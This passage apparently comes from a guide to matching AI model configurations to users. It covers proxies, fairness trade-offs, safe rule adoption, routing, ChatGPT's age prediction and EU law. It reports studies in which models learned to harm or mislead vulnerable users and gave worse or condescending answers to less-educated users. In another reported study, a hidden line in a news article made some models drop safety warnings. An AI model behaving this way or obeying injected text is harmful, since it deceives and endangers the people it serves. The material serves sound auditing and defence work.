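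The closest evidence about vulnerable people comes from users' ratings of Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's words or judgments, often with regret. The share of thumbs-up stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

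This is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because people choose whether to rate a conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Severe cases were also rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model (a model trained to predict which replies people prefer) to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of harmful replies barely changed. Training that uses more than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore avoid the worst of the problem.

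These studies suggest that some real users reward replies that are bad for them, which seemed the most artificial assumption in Williams and colleagues' simulation. None of the studies found a deployed model that singled out vulnerable people.

### Why deleting the sensitive question is not enough

Covariates can be proxies too. Suppose a company offers a careful model that answers 90% of questions correctly and a breezy one that answers 80% correctly, with the same rates for all users. Graduates give the careful model a thumbs-up 10 percentage points more often than the breezy one. People without a degree favor the breezy model by the same margin, perhaps because it uses plainer language. The company doesn't want to sort people by education, so it deletes that variable. But it keeps a question about whether the user subscribes to a newspaper, which may be a proxy for education.

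If 40% of users have no degree, and 80% of them say they have no subscription compared with 20% of graduates, then 73% of the non-subscribers have no degree. The breezy model raises thumbs-up ratings by 4.5 points among non-subscribers and lowers them by 7.1 points among subscribers, so a rule fitted to ratings gives the breezy model to all non-subscribers.

| Rule | No degree: share given breezy model | Graduates: share given breezy model | No degree: correct answers | Graduates: correct answers |
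|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model for all | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Rule based on degree | 100% | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Rule based on newspapers | 80% | 20% | 82% | 88% |

Deleting the variable shrinks the gap in correct answers from 10 points to 6, but a longer questionnaire would widen it again. If the answer to each of several harmless questions matches a person's education 75% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of three answers matches it 84% of the time and the majority of five 90%. The company also can't measure the gap any more, because it no longer records which group each person belongs to. It would do better to keep the sensitive variable out of the rule but store it securely so that it can check the gap.

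The proxy can be arbitrary. In one of Williams and colleagues' variations, half the users were vulnerable, and the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to behave harmfully towards users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another variation, the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

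### Models that answer some people less well

A company that puts survey answers into a model's prompt may also unintentionally change the quality of the replies. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native English speakers than without a biography. On 1,000 science questions the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

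Claude Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time. Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets of questions, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same across countries.

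These models are old now, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their invented biographies were caricatures. Few people tell a chatbot about their small village, but poor English shows in every message. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on English writing requests that varied in fluency, with 190,911 variants in all. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but their answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers. This may be partly because unclear requests are harder to fulfil, but the people who write them get worse answers whatever the cause.

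Newer models seem to react less to a plain statement of who someone is. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 100 everyday questions that each required certain critical facts in a good answer. Cahyono added one line to the model's memory saying that the user spoke English as a second language, left school at 15, had a low income or was dyslexic. The largest effect was an 8-point rise in the share of answers that left out something critical, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Cahyono measured omissions, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured accuracy and refusals, so this isn't a strict replication.

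A stored preference did much more harm. When the memory said that the user "prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers missing something critical rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these incomplete answers gave no hint that anything was missing. A preference for short answers had become a proxy for not needing a safety warning. If people with less education ask for simple answers more often, asking about length will also bring back the difference in treatment that newer models otherwise seem to avoid.

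A partial remedy is to choose the essential points of an answer before looking at the person's profile. Cahyono had the models first list one to three such points using only the question and the relevant facts, then write the answer in the style the user wanted. In a harder test, where the user also asked for simplicity, this cut incomplete answers from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 68% to 44% for Gemini.

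### What a fair rule costs

A company can also build fairness into the search for a rule. The simplest way is to require that both groups do equally well, but this can backfire. The table shows the rates of accepted drafts for first-language and second-language writers under four invented rules. The two groups are equal in size.

| Rule | First language | Second language | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
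| A | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.670 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.665 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.650 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |

Only rule D has no gap, but both groups do better under B or C. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, avoid such choices by working in two steps. They first keep only the rules on the Pareto frontier, meaning those where no other rule would help one group without hurting the other. To find them, they maximise

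$$\alpha V_1(\pi) + (1 - \alpha) V_2(\pi)$$

for different weights $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the rule's values for the two groups. Then they choose the fairest rule on the frontier. Here the frontier contains A, B and C, and the fairest by the size of the gap is C.

Rule C produces 2 fewer accepted drafts per 100 users than rule A, which has the best average. Second-language writers gain 4 points under C, while first-language writers lose 8. Rule B narrows the gap between the two groups by half as much as C but loses at most a quarter as many accepted drafts, so a company might reasonably prefer B. Statistical analysis can provide these numbers, but someone still has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth.

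The choice of fairness measure also matters, because giving the same share of each group the same treatment can make both groups worse off. Suppose the company requires equal shares for the supportive style, which helps novices by 8 points and hurts experienced users by 6. If 60% of second-language writers and 20% of first-language writers are novices, the matched rule gives the style to those same shares. Setting both shares to 40% takes the style away from some second-language novices and gives it to some experienced first-language writers. On average, second-language writers lose 1.6 points and first-language writers lose 1.2.

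### When answers have consequences

People in a trial have little reason to lie about themselves, because nothing depends on their answers. This changes once the company puts the rule into use. Random mistakes in survey answers shrink the gain from matching by a predictable amount, but lies depend on the rule itself.

In the earlier routing example, at a price of 0.12, matching had a value of 0.690 and using either model alone had a value of 0.650. Suppose the router relies on users to mark their queries as hard. Users have a reason to mark easy queries as hard too, because the large model is 4 points more accurate on those and users don't pay for it. If they all learn to mark every query as hard, every query goes to the large model and the entire gain from matching disappears. This problem would not have shown up in the trial, because the marks didn't affect which model answered a query.

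Munro (2020), in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, shows that the best rule in such a case can involve some randomness, even for people who benefit from the option on average. Suppose that marking a query as hard means filling in a form, which annoys users as much as a 3-point drop in accuracy. If the form guarantees the large model, a user with an easy query gains 4 points for 3 points of annoyance and fills it in. If the company sends only 70% of marked queries to the large model, the expected gain is 2.8 points and the form is no longer worth the trouble. People with hard queries still fill it in, because they expect to gain 14 points. Leaving the annoyance aside, the value is

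$$0.650 + 0.5 \times 0.7 \times (0.20 - 0.12) = 0.678,$$

so the company keeps 70% of the gain instead of none of it. In practice it wouldn't know how much the form annoys people. Munro's solution is a sequence of experiments that try out different rules and measure how people respond to each.

The alternative is to rely on information that is hard to fake. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimate how hard it is for people to change each behaviour and build that difficulty into the rule. In a field experiment in Kenya, where people could earn money by changing how they used their phones, rules built this way did better than standard ones. The writing company's users can claim to be novices with one click but would find it harder to invent an old draft. A determined user could still submit a deliberately bad one.

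Lying can also be a sign that the rule is wrong, because people have no reason to lie when the version assigned to their group serves them best. If many experienced writers claim to be novices, the company should find out what they like about the supportive style before trying to catch them.

Someone other than the user can change the answers the user gets. Cahyono had models summarise a news article containing a line that asked AI assistants to remember that this user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved this as the user's own preference every time. Their later answers to unrelated questions left out something critical in 93% and 84% of cases, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. The answers of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't change. A company that lets a model fill in the user's profile therefore needs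 to record where each entry came from.

### Changing one answer at a time

The simplest check on a covariate is to change one answer, keep everything else fixed and see whether the result changes. For a small policy tree, the company can do this for every question and every user in seconds. For a model that reads the profile, the company has to compare replies, and repeat each comparison because replies vary by chance. Cahyono's experiments work this way. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to conversations, using pairs of dialogues in which the assistant's earlier turns are identical and only the hints about the user's race, gender or age differ, such as foods and hobbies.

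Testing a rule by changing one answer can miss a proxy, though. In the newspaper example, the rule doesn't use education, so changing a user's education has no effect, yet people without a degree are four times as likely to get the worse model. To detect this, the company has to compare which models the two groups receive. The test can also miss the effect of questions that overlap. If a rule follows the majority of three answers that each match education 75% of the time, changing a given one makes no difference for about 62% of users.

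How an audit signals the user's group also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that a model's replies varied more when the same group was signalled in different ways than when different groups were signalled in the same way. A name, a dialect and a direct statement may therefore produce different results even when they point to the same group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found more bias with very explicit cues, which real users may seldom give. An audit that tests only "the user is a woman" could overstate bias in ordinary use and miss the effects of dialect. The company should test the signals its own users send.

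### Measuring something else, in the right people

To check the outcome, the company needs a second measure that it didn't use to build the rule, and it should fail in different ways from the first. A pleasant tone raises both hearts and thumbs-up, so one is a poor check on the other. An independent grader's verdict on the draft is better, but it stays useful only while the company keeps it out of the selection process.

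*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measuring a wider set of outcomes can add. The study randomly assigned people to a chatbot with access to their survey answers, their earlier conversations, or no personal information. The 992 people in the analysis talked to their assigned chatbot about their relationships on five days. People noticed the personalisation, but they found the survey-based chatbot no more useful or competent than the one without personal information, and felt no closer to it.

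The groups did differ on other measures. After the first session, people with the survey-based chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, although this difference later mostly disappeared. People with the memory-based chatbot were similarly reluctant before it had anything to remember, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off more than the information did. By the end, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group was. A company that looked only at usefulness ratings would have missed both effects. The study measured many outcomes, so some of these differences could be due to chance. It also didn't test a matching rule, because everyone in a group got the same kind of chatbot.

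The company should apply its second measure to the people whose treatment the rule changes. In the praise example, accepted drafts fall by 2 points overall, and the company would need about 18,000 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Among users who get the praise, accepted drafts fall by 20 points, and about 190 users are enough.

The same applies to reading conversations. If a model harms 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users, and a reviewer who finds one or two may dismiss them as accidents. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the kinds of conversation the model trained on, since general benchmarks may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. When a model has learned its own rule, nobody has a list of the people it targets. To find them, the company can give the old and new versions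 the same profiles and messages, then review the users whose replies changed most first.

An AI judge can help with the reading, but it is better at finding blatant harm than subtle harm. In Williams and colleagues' tests, it reliably detected encouragement of drug use or theft in the therapy chats. It often missed the booking assistant's attempts to talk people out of a trip, which look like ordinary advice to anyone who doesn't know that the booking tool has just failed.

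## Putting a rule into use and limiting its harm

A company that has tested its rule still has to decide how much risk of making things worse it will accept. With the method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the company chooses a minimum acceptable performance and an error probability $\delta$, and the method returns a rule that falls below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$.

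If the minimum is the value of the current default $\pi_0$, the company adopts a new rule only when it is confident that the rule is better. The condition, which *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) writes out for self-driving cars, is

$$\pi_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{new}} & \text{if } L_\delta(\pi_{\text{new}}) > V(\pi_0), \\ \pi_0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

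where $L_\delta$ is a lower confidence bound on the new rule's value. This works well if the company knows the default's success rate from years of use. The writing company has only its trial, so its estimate for all-direct is uncertain too, and it should test the *gain* instead, as before. With $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is the estimated gain minus 1.645 standard errors. The table assumes an estimated gain of 3.2 points, the true figure in the original example.

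| Test users | Lower bound on the gain (points) | Decision | Chance of adopting the rule if the true gain is 3.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.4 | Keep direct for all | 31% |
| 1,500 | +0.6 | Adopt | 64% |
| 3,000 | +1.3 | Adopt | 88% |

These bounds assume that the estimate follows a bell curve. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls such methods "semi-safe" because they would be safe except that they rely on a false but reasonable assumption. A semi-safe method is good enough for choosing between two writing styles. A strictly safe method needs far more data. The simplest one, Hoeffding's inequality, assumes only that outcomes have known limits. With 3,000 users, it would subtract 8.9 points from the estimate instead of 1.9, and the company would need about 23,400 users to adopt the same rule.

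### When the old rule left nothing to chance

Suppose the company has for years given the supportive style to everyone who finished five or fewer long pieces in the past year, and the direct style to everyone else. It is now considering whether to raise the cutoff. Weighting the data can't help because there is no overlap: nobody with six pieces has ever had the supportive style.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, developed a method for this situation. They assume some limit on how outcomes can vary between similar people, and choose the rule with the best worst case:

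$$\pi_{\text{safe}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in M}\ V(\pi; m).$$

$M$ contains every pattern of outcomes that fits both the data and the assumption. The old rule is one of the candidates, and we can calculate its value from the data. So if the assumption holds, the chosen rule can't do worse than the old one, apart from sampling error.

In this invented example, people with five pieces succeed 66% of the time with the supportive style.

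| Long pieces finished | Success with direct | Worst case with supportive, if it changes by at most 1 point per piece | Worst case with supportive, if it changes by at most 5 points per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62% | 65% | 61% |
| 7 | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| 8 | 64% | 63% | 51% |

Under the first assumption, the company can safely give the supportive style to people with six or seven pieces, but under the second it should change nothing. The data are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how smoothly the company thinks success varies with experience. It could test this assumption by giving the supportive style to a random tenth of people with six to eight pieces.

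Courts can't experiment so freely. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a risk score that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whom to release before trial. They found that the county could safely improve the scoring by classifying people as lower risk, if it gives a low enough weight to avoiding new violent crimes. Someone has to choose that weight, because it can't be estimated from arrest data.

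Both methods protect the default even when it is the worse option, as all-direct is for novices.

### Cutting costs without letting quality slip

A company may also want to save money while keeping users reasonably happy. The router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, from October 2026, minimises the total cost of answering $T$ queries subject to

$$P\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_t \ge 1 - \epsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

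where $Y_t$ is 1 if answer $t$ satisfies the user and 0 if it doesn't. With 1,000 queries, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 800 answers must satisfy users, with a probability of 95%. An expected rate of exactly 80% isn't enough, because bad luck would push about half of all runs below 800. The router has to aim for about 82%.

The router keeps a running measure of how far satisfaction has fallen behind, $\lambda$, which starts at zero. For each query it does the following:

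1. It makes an optimistic estimate $U(a)$ of the chance that each model $a$ will satisfy the user, using an upper confidence bound.
2. It picks the model with the lowest value of $c(a) - \lambda\, U(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the model's cost.
3. It observes whether the user is satisfied and changes $\lambda$ to $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(1 - \epsilon + \rho - Y_t)\}$.

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ moves, and $\rho$ is a safety buffer. With the test settings, each bad answer raises $\lambda$ by about 0.134 and each good one lowers it by 0.024. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 and has an estimated satisfaction rate of 75%, while a premium one costs 0.5 and has a rate of 90%. The router uses the cheap model until $\lambda$ passes 2.7, then switches to the premium one until satisfaction recovers.

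The method also needs a fallback model that the company already knows will satisfy users more often than the target rate. If no model is that reliable, the company can't promise to meet the target.

In simulations of 1,000 queries, the new router stayed close to the required 95% probability. A router that ignored the query cost more, and one that controlled only the *expected* satisfaction missed the requirement. The new router also missed it when the researchers removed either $\lambda$ or the buffer. Another test used 100 real queries and five real models but simulated user satisfaction, using a formula based on an AI judge's scores of the answers on six qualities.

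The mathematical guarantee applies only to runs much longer than these tests. For $\delta = 0.05$, the proof uses a buffer of $14.8/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.47 for 1,000 queries, so the router would have to aim for a satisfaction rate of 127%. The tests also used only about a tenth of that buffer and shrank the bonus for uncertainty to 0.5% of its theoretical size. The good results are therefore evidence only about these simulations, and a company would need its own trial before promising customers anything.

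A system can also meet a target for all users together while serving one group badly. If 90% of experienced users and 65% of novices are satisfied, the overall rate is exactly 80%. In one of the paper's experiments, giving each of three simulated users a separate $\lambda$ and separate estimates met the target for each of them at a lower cost than pooling their data. The writing company could do the same for novices and experienced users.

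### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a safe default on a very large scale when it estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18. It announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and admitted there that even the most advanced systems would "sometimes struggle to predict age". The rollout began on 20 January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists covariates that include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds the general topics people talk about.

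OpenAI accepts a user's statement that they are under 18, but its age prediction can override a date of birth that makes them an adult. OpenAI calls this "an extra safety check". It is probably needed because a 15-year-old who wants the adult version can easily enter a false date of birth.

When OpenAI is unsure, it gives people the teen version. This makes sense if mistakes about minors are worse than mistakes about adults. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is a minor, $C_m$ the harm of giving a minor the adult version and $C_a$ the harm of giving an adult the teen version. The teen version is the better choice when

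$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_m}.$$

If a mistake about a minor is nine times as bad as one about an adult, the threshold for treating someone as a minor is a 10% probability that they are one, and about nine in ten of the people just above it are adults. OpenAI hasn't published a threshold, but in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom and concedes that asking for ID is "a privacy compromise for adults".

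Some adults ended up in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described complaints from subscribers and suggested that late-night use or questions about teenage topics might trigger the error. To leave the teen version, an adult verifies their age with a company called Persona, using a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Some users still refused on principle, and one wrote that they would cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

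An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager loses more now than in January. At first the teen version of ChatGPT mostly reduced sensitive content, such as gore and sexual role play. In August 2026 it became a separate product, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as built for learning. It can steer people who want a quick answer towards working through the problem themselves, and it must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it also reminds people more often to take a break. In November, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reported that teenagers would also lose access to practical details about weapons, even with no sign of violent intent. An adult crime novelist mistaken for a teenager would lose access to those details too.

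### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI's January announcement gave no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would mean about 12 million minors mistaken for adults. The report gave no figure for adults mistaken for minors.

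That second rate matters a great deal because most users are adults. In the table, the system catches 88% of minors, in line with the reported figure. The other rates are illustrative assumptions.

| Minors among the accounts checked | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors flagged per 10,000 accounts | Adults flagged per 10,000 accounts | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 880 | 450 | 34% |
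| 10% | 1% | 880 | 90 | 9% |
| 3% | 5% | 264 | 485 | 65% |
| 3% | 1% | 264 | 97 | 27% |

The lower rows may be closer to reality, because people who admit to being under 18 go straight to the teen version and the prediction matters only for the rest. If 3% of the rest are minors, a system that is right about 95% of adults would flag nearly two adults for every minor. With 900 million adults, a 5% error rate would wrongly put 45 million of them in the teen version.

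A test by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found mistakes in the other direction (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. The test can't be used to estimate an error rate, since the testers may have used ChatGPT at the hours and in the patterns of working adults. But ChatGPT clearly isn't making full use of what people tell it if it misses an explicit statement of age. Shared devices cause another kind of error, because a child who uses a parent's account may inherit an adult profile (Built In, *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?*).

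Fowler also questions whether the teen version is safer. The group had tested accounts registered to teenagers before the August launch and repeated many of the tests afterwards. Among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Other protections worked, including refusing sexual role play. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the new version caused the fall, since OpenAI may have changed the model for other reasons. Still, a company should test a default on the people who will get it rather than assume from its name that it is safe.

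Complaints are a poor measure of age-classification errors. Adults who are given the minors' version complain, but minors who are given the adult version have no reason to, so a company that adjusted its classifier to reduce complaints would gradually give more minors the adult version. It would learn more by inviting a random sample of account holders to verify their age, though people who decline may differ from those who accept.

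### Keeping a random group

Once every novice gets the supportive style, the writing company can't tell whether the style still helps them. The solution is a holdout, a small group of users whom the rule doesn't control. Suppose 100,000 people each use the assistant for one session a month, and the company puts a random 5% of them in the holdout. It could give everyone in the holdout the direct style, or choose between the two styles for each person by coin flip.

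| Holdout of 5,000 people | Accepted drafts lost per month | Margin of error for the effect on novices | Margin of error for the effect on experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All direct | 160 | ±2.2 points | Can't be estimated |
| Half direct, half supportive | 170 | ±3.1 points | ±2.5 points |

The coin flip is the better choice here because it has almost the same downside and also shows whether experienced users have started to do better with the supportive style. A company with 5,000 users a month would need to hold out a larger share of them, because a 5% all-direct holdout would contain only 100 novices, giving a margin of error of about 10 points.

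The group should be permanent, but replacing its members every few months spreads the burden and still leaves time to measure slow outcomes, such as whether novices learn to write on their own.

Some holdouts would be unethical. For example, a company should not randomly assign users it knows are 13 to a chatbot meant for adults. It could instead compare two versions of the teen protections that it believes are both acceptable.

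### Watching for harm and deciding when to stop

The company should monitor results for each group as well as the overall average. Suppose 2% of users are novices writing in a second language, and their success rate falls by 10 percentage points. The overall rate then falls by 0.2 points, which is less than the ordinary random variation of about 0.3 points either way in a month with 100,000 users. The 10-point fall would be clear in the separate results for the 2,000 users affected.

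The company also needs to monitor the survey answers. If the share of self-described novices rises from 40% to 55%, the company may have attracted new kinds of users, or people may have learned which answer gets them the style they like. In either case, the original estimates no longer describe the people who give that answer.

The company should write down the stopping conditions before launch, when nobody has a reason to defend the rule. Frequent checks cause false alarms. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per check cuts that chance to about 5%, but real harm then takes longer to detect. The company can use both thresholds, having someone read a sample of the group's conversations when a check crosses the 5% threshold and automatically returning the group to the best single option when a check crosses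 the 0.1% threshold. A serious incident, such as the assistant encouraging someone to hurt themselves, should stop the rule immediately, without any statistical test.

Model updates require new tests because they change the options being matched to users. For instance, an update might make the direct style gentler and remove the reason for matching. The company can first release the update to a random half of users and compare the old and new versions within each subgroup over the same weeks.

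Each repeated test adds to the risk of accepting a bad rule. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally gave $2\delta$ as the upper limit on the risk of accepting at least one bad rule over $k$ rounds. Thomas corrected this limit to $k\delta$ in 2017, in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. For a company that retests monthly with $\delta = 5\%$, the limit for a year is therefore 60% instead of 10%. The actual risk is lower if most of the candidates are good. To keep the yearly limit at 5%, the company would have to use a $\delta$ of about 0.4% in each test. With 3,000 test users, its chance of adopting a rule with a true gain of 3.2 points would then fall from 88% to 58%.

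### Letting users choose

Matching might be unnecessary if people could pick the configuration that suits them. They know things about themselves that surveys don't cover. How much choice helps depends on unmeasured differences within each group. If, as in the earlier example, 36% of experienced users succeed only with direct and 30% only with supportive, letting them choose beats giving everyone direct if those for whom the style matters pick correctly more than about 55% of the time. If nobody succeeds only with supportive, letting users choose can't improve on giving everyone direct.

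Letting people choose also respects their wishes when the company has misjudged them. An experienced novelist writing a first grant application, for example, may want more explanation than the rule allows. If the rule relies on a proxy for class or disability, a visible switch lets people opt out even if the company hasn't noticed the problem.

One argument against letting users choose is that what they like can differ from what helps them. Users who want reassurance would choose the configuration that praises every draft, and in the earlier example their success rate would drop by 20 points. A trained model that targets gullible users has the same result, although users who choose for themselves at least know what they picked. Choice also does little for the many people who never open the settings, and it makes the data harder to interpret because people who choose the supportive style differ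 from those who don't.

For a writing assistant, it is probably best to let the rule set a default and give users an obvious way to change it. The company could tell novices, "You're getting detailed explanations because you said you're new to writing," and put a switch next to the message. It could also show both styles on the user's first paragraph, so that people choose after seeing each one instead of relying on a label. In the holdout, the company can assign the default at random and still let people switch. Comparing everyone by the default they were assigned, whether or not they switched, gives an unbiased estimate of the default's effect.

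Telling people how the rule works makes it easier to cheat. This hardly matters if both options cost the company the same, since an experienced writer who claims to be a novice is only choosing a style. It matters when someone else pays for the choice, as with an expensive model that is free to users, or when the rule exists to restrict people. OpenAI can drop its automatic router and let people pick their own model, but it can't let 13-year-olds pick the adult version, so it relies on disclosure and appeal. When a new prediction moves someone to the teen version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can also check their age category in the settings.

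### Sensitive answers under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data law, treats this kind of matching as profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. It gives special protection to data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, among other things. A company needs a specific exception to use answers about these subjects, usually the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection extends to data that reveal these traits indirectly, so deleting a sensitive question may not be enough if the company infers the trait from other answers.

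The law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Choosing an assistant's tone probably doesn't qualify, but denying someone a service might. If such a decision uses sensitive data, the company needs the person's explicit consent or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. People can also object to some kinds of profiling, and OpenAI gives an address for objections to age prediction. OpenAI introduced that system later in the EU because of "regional requirements". The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so a company should check the current text.

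The special restrictions normally don't apply to the writing company's question about experience. They probably would apply to a question about dyslexia, because the answer concerns health. A company that used the charity experiment's questions about religion and political party to match people in the EU would need their explicit consent. It might also need explicit consent to ask about abortion, since the answer can reveal both religion and party.
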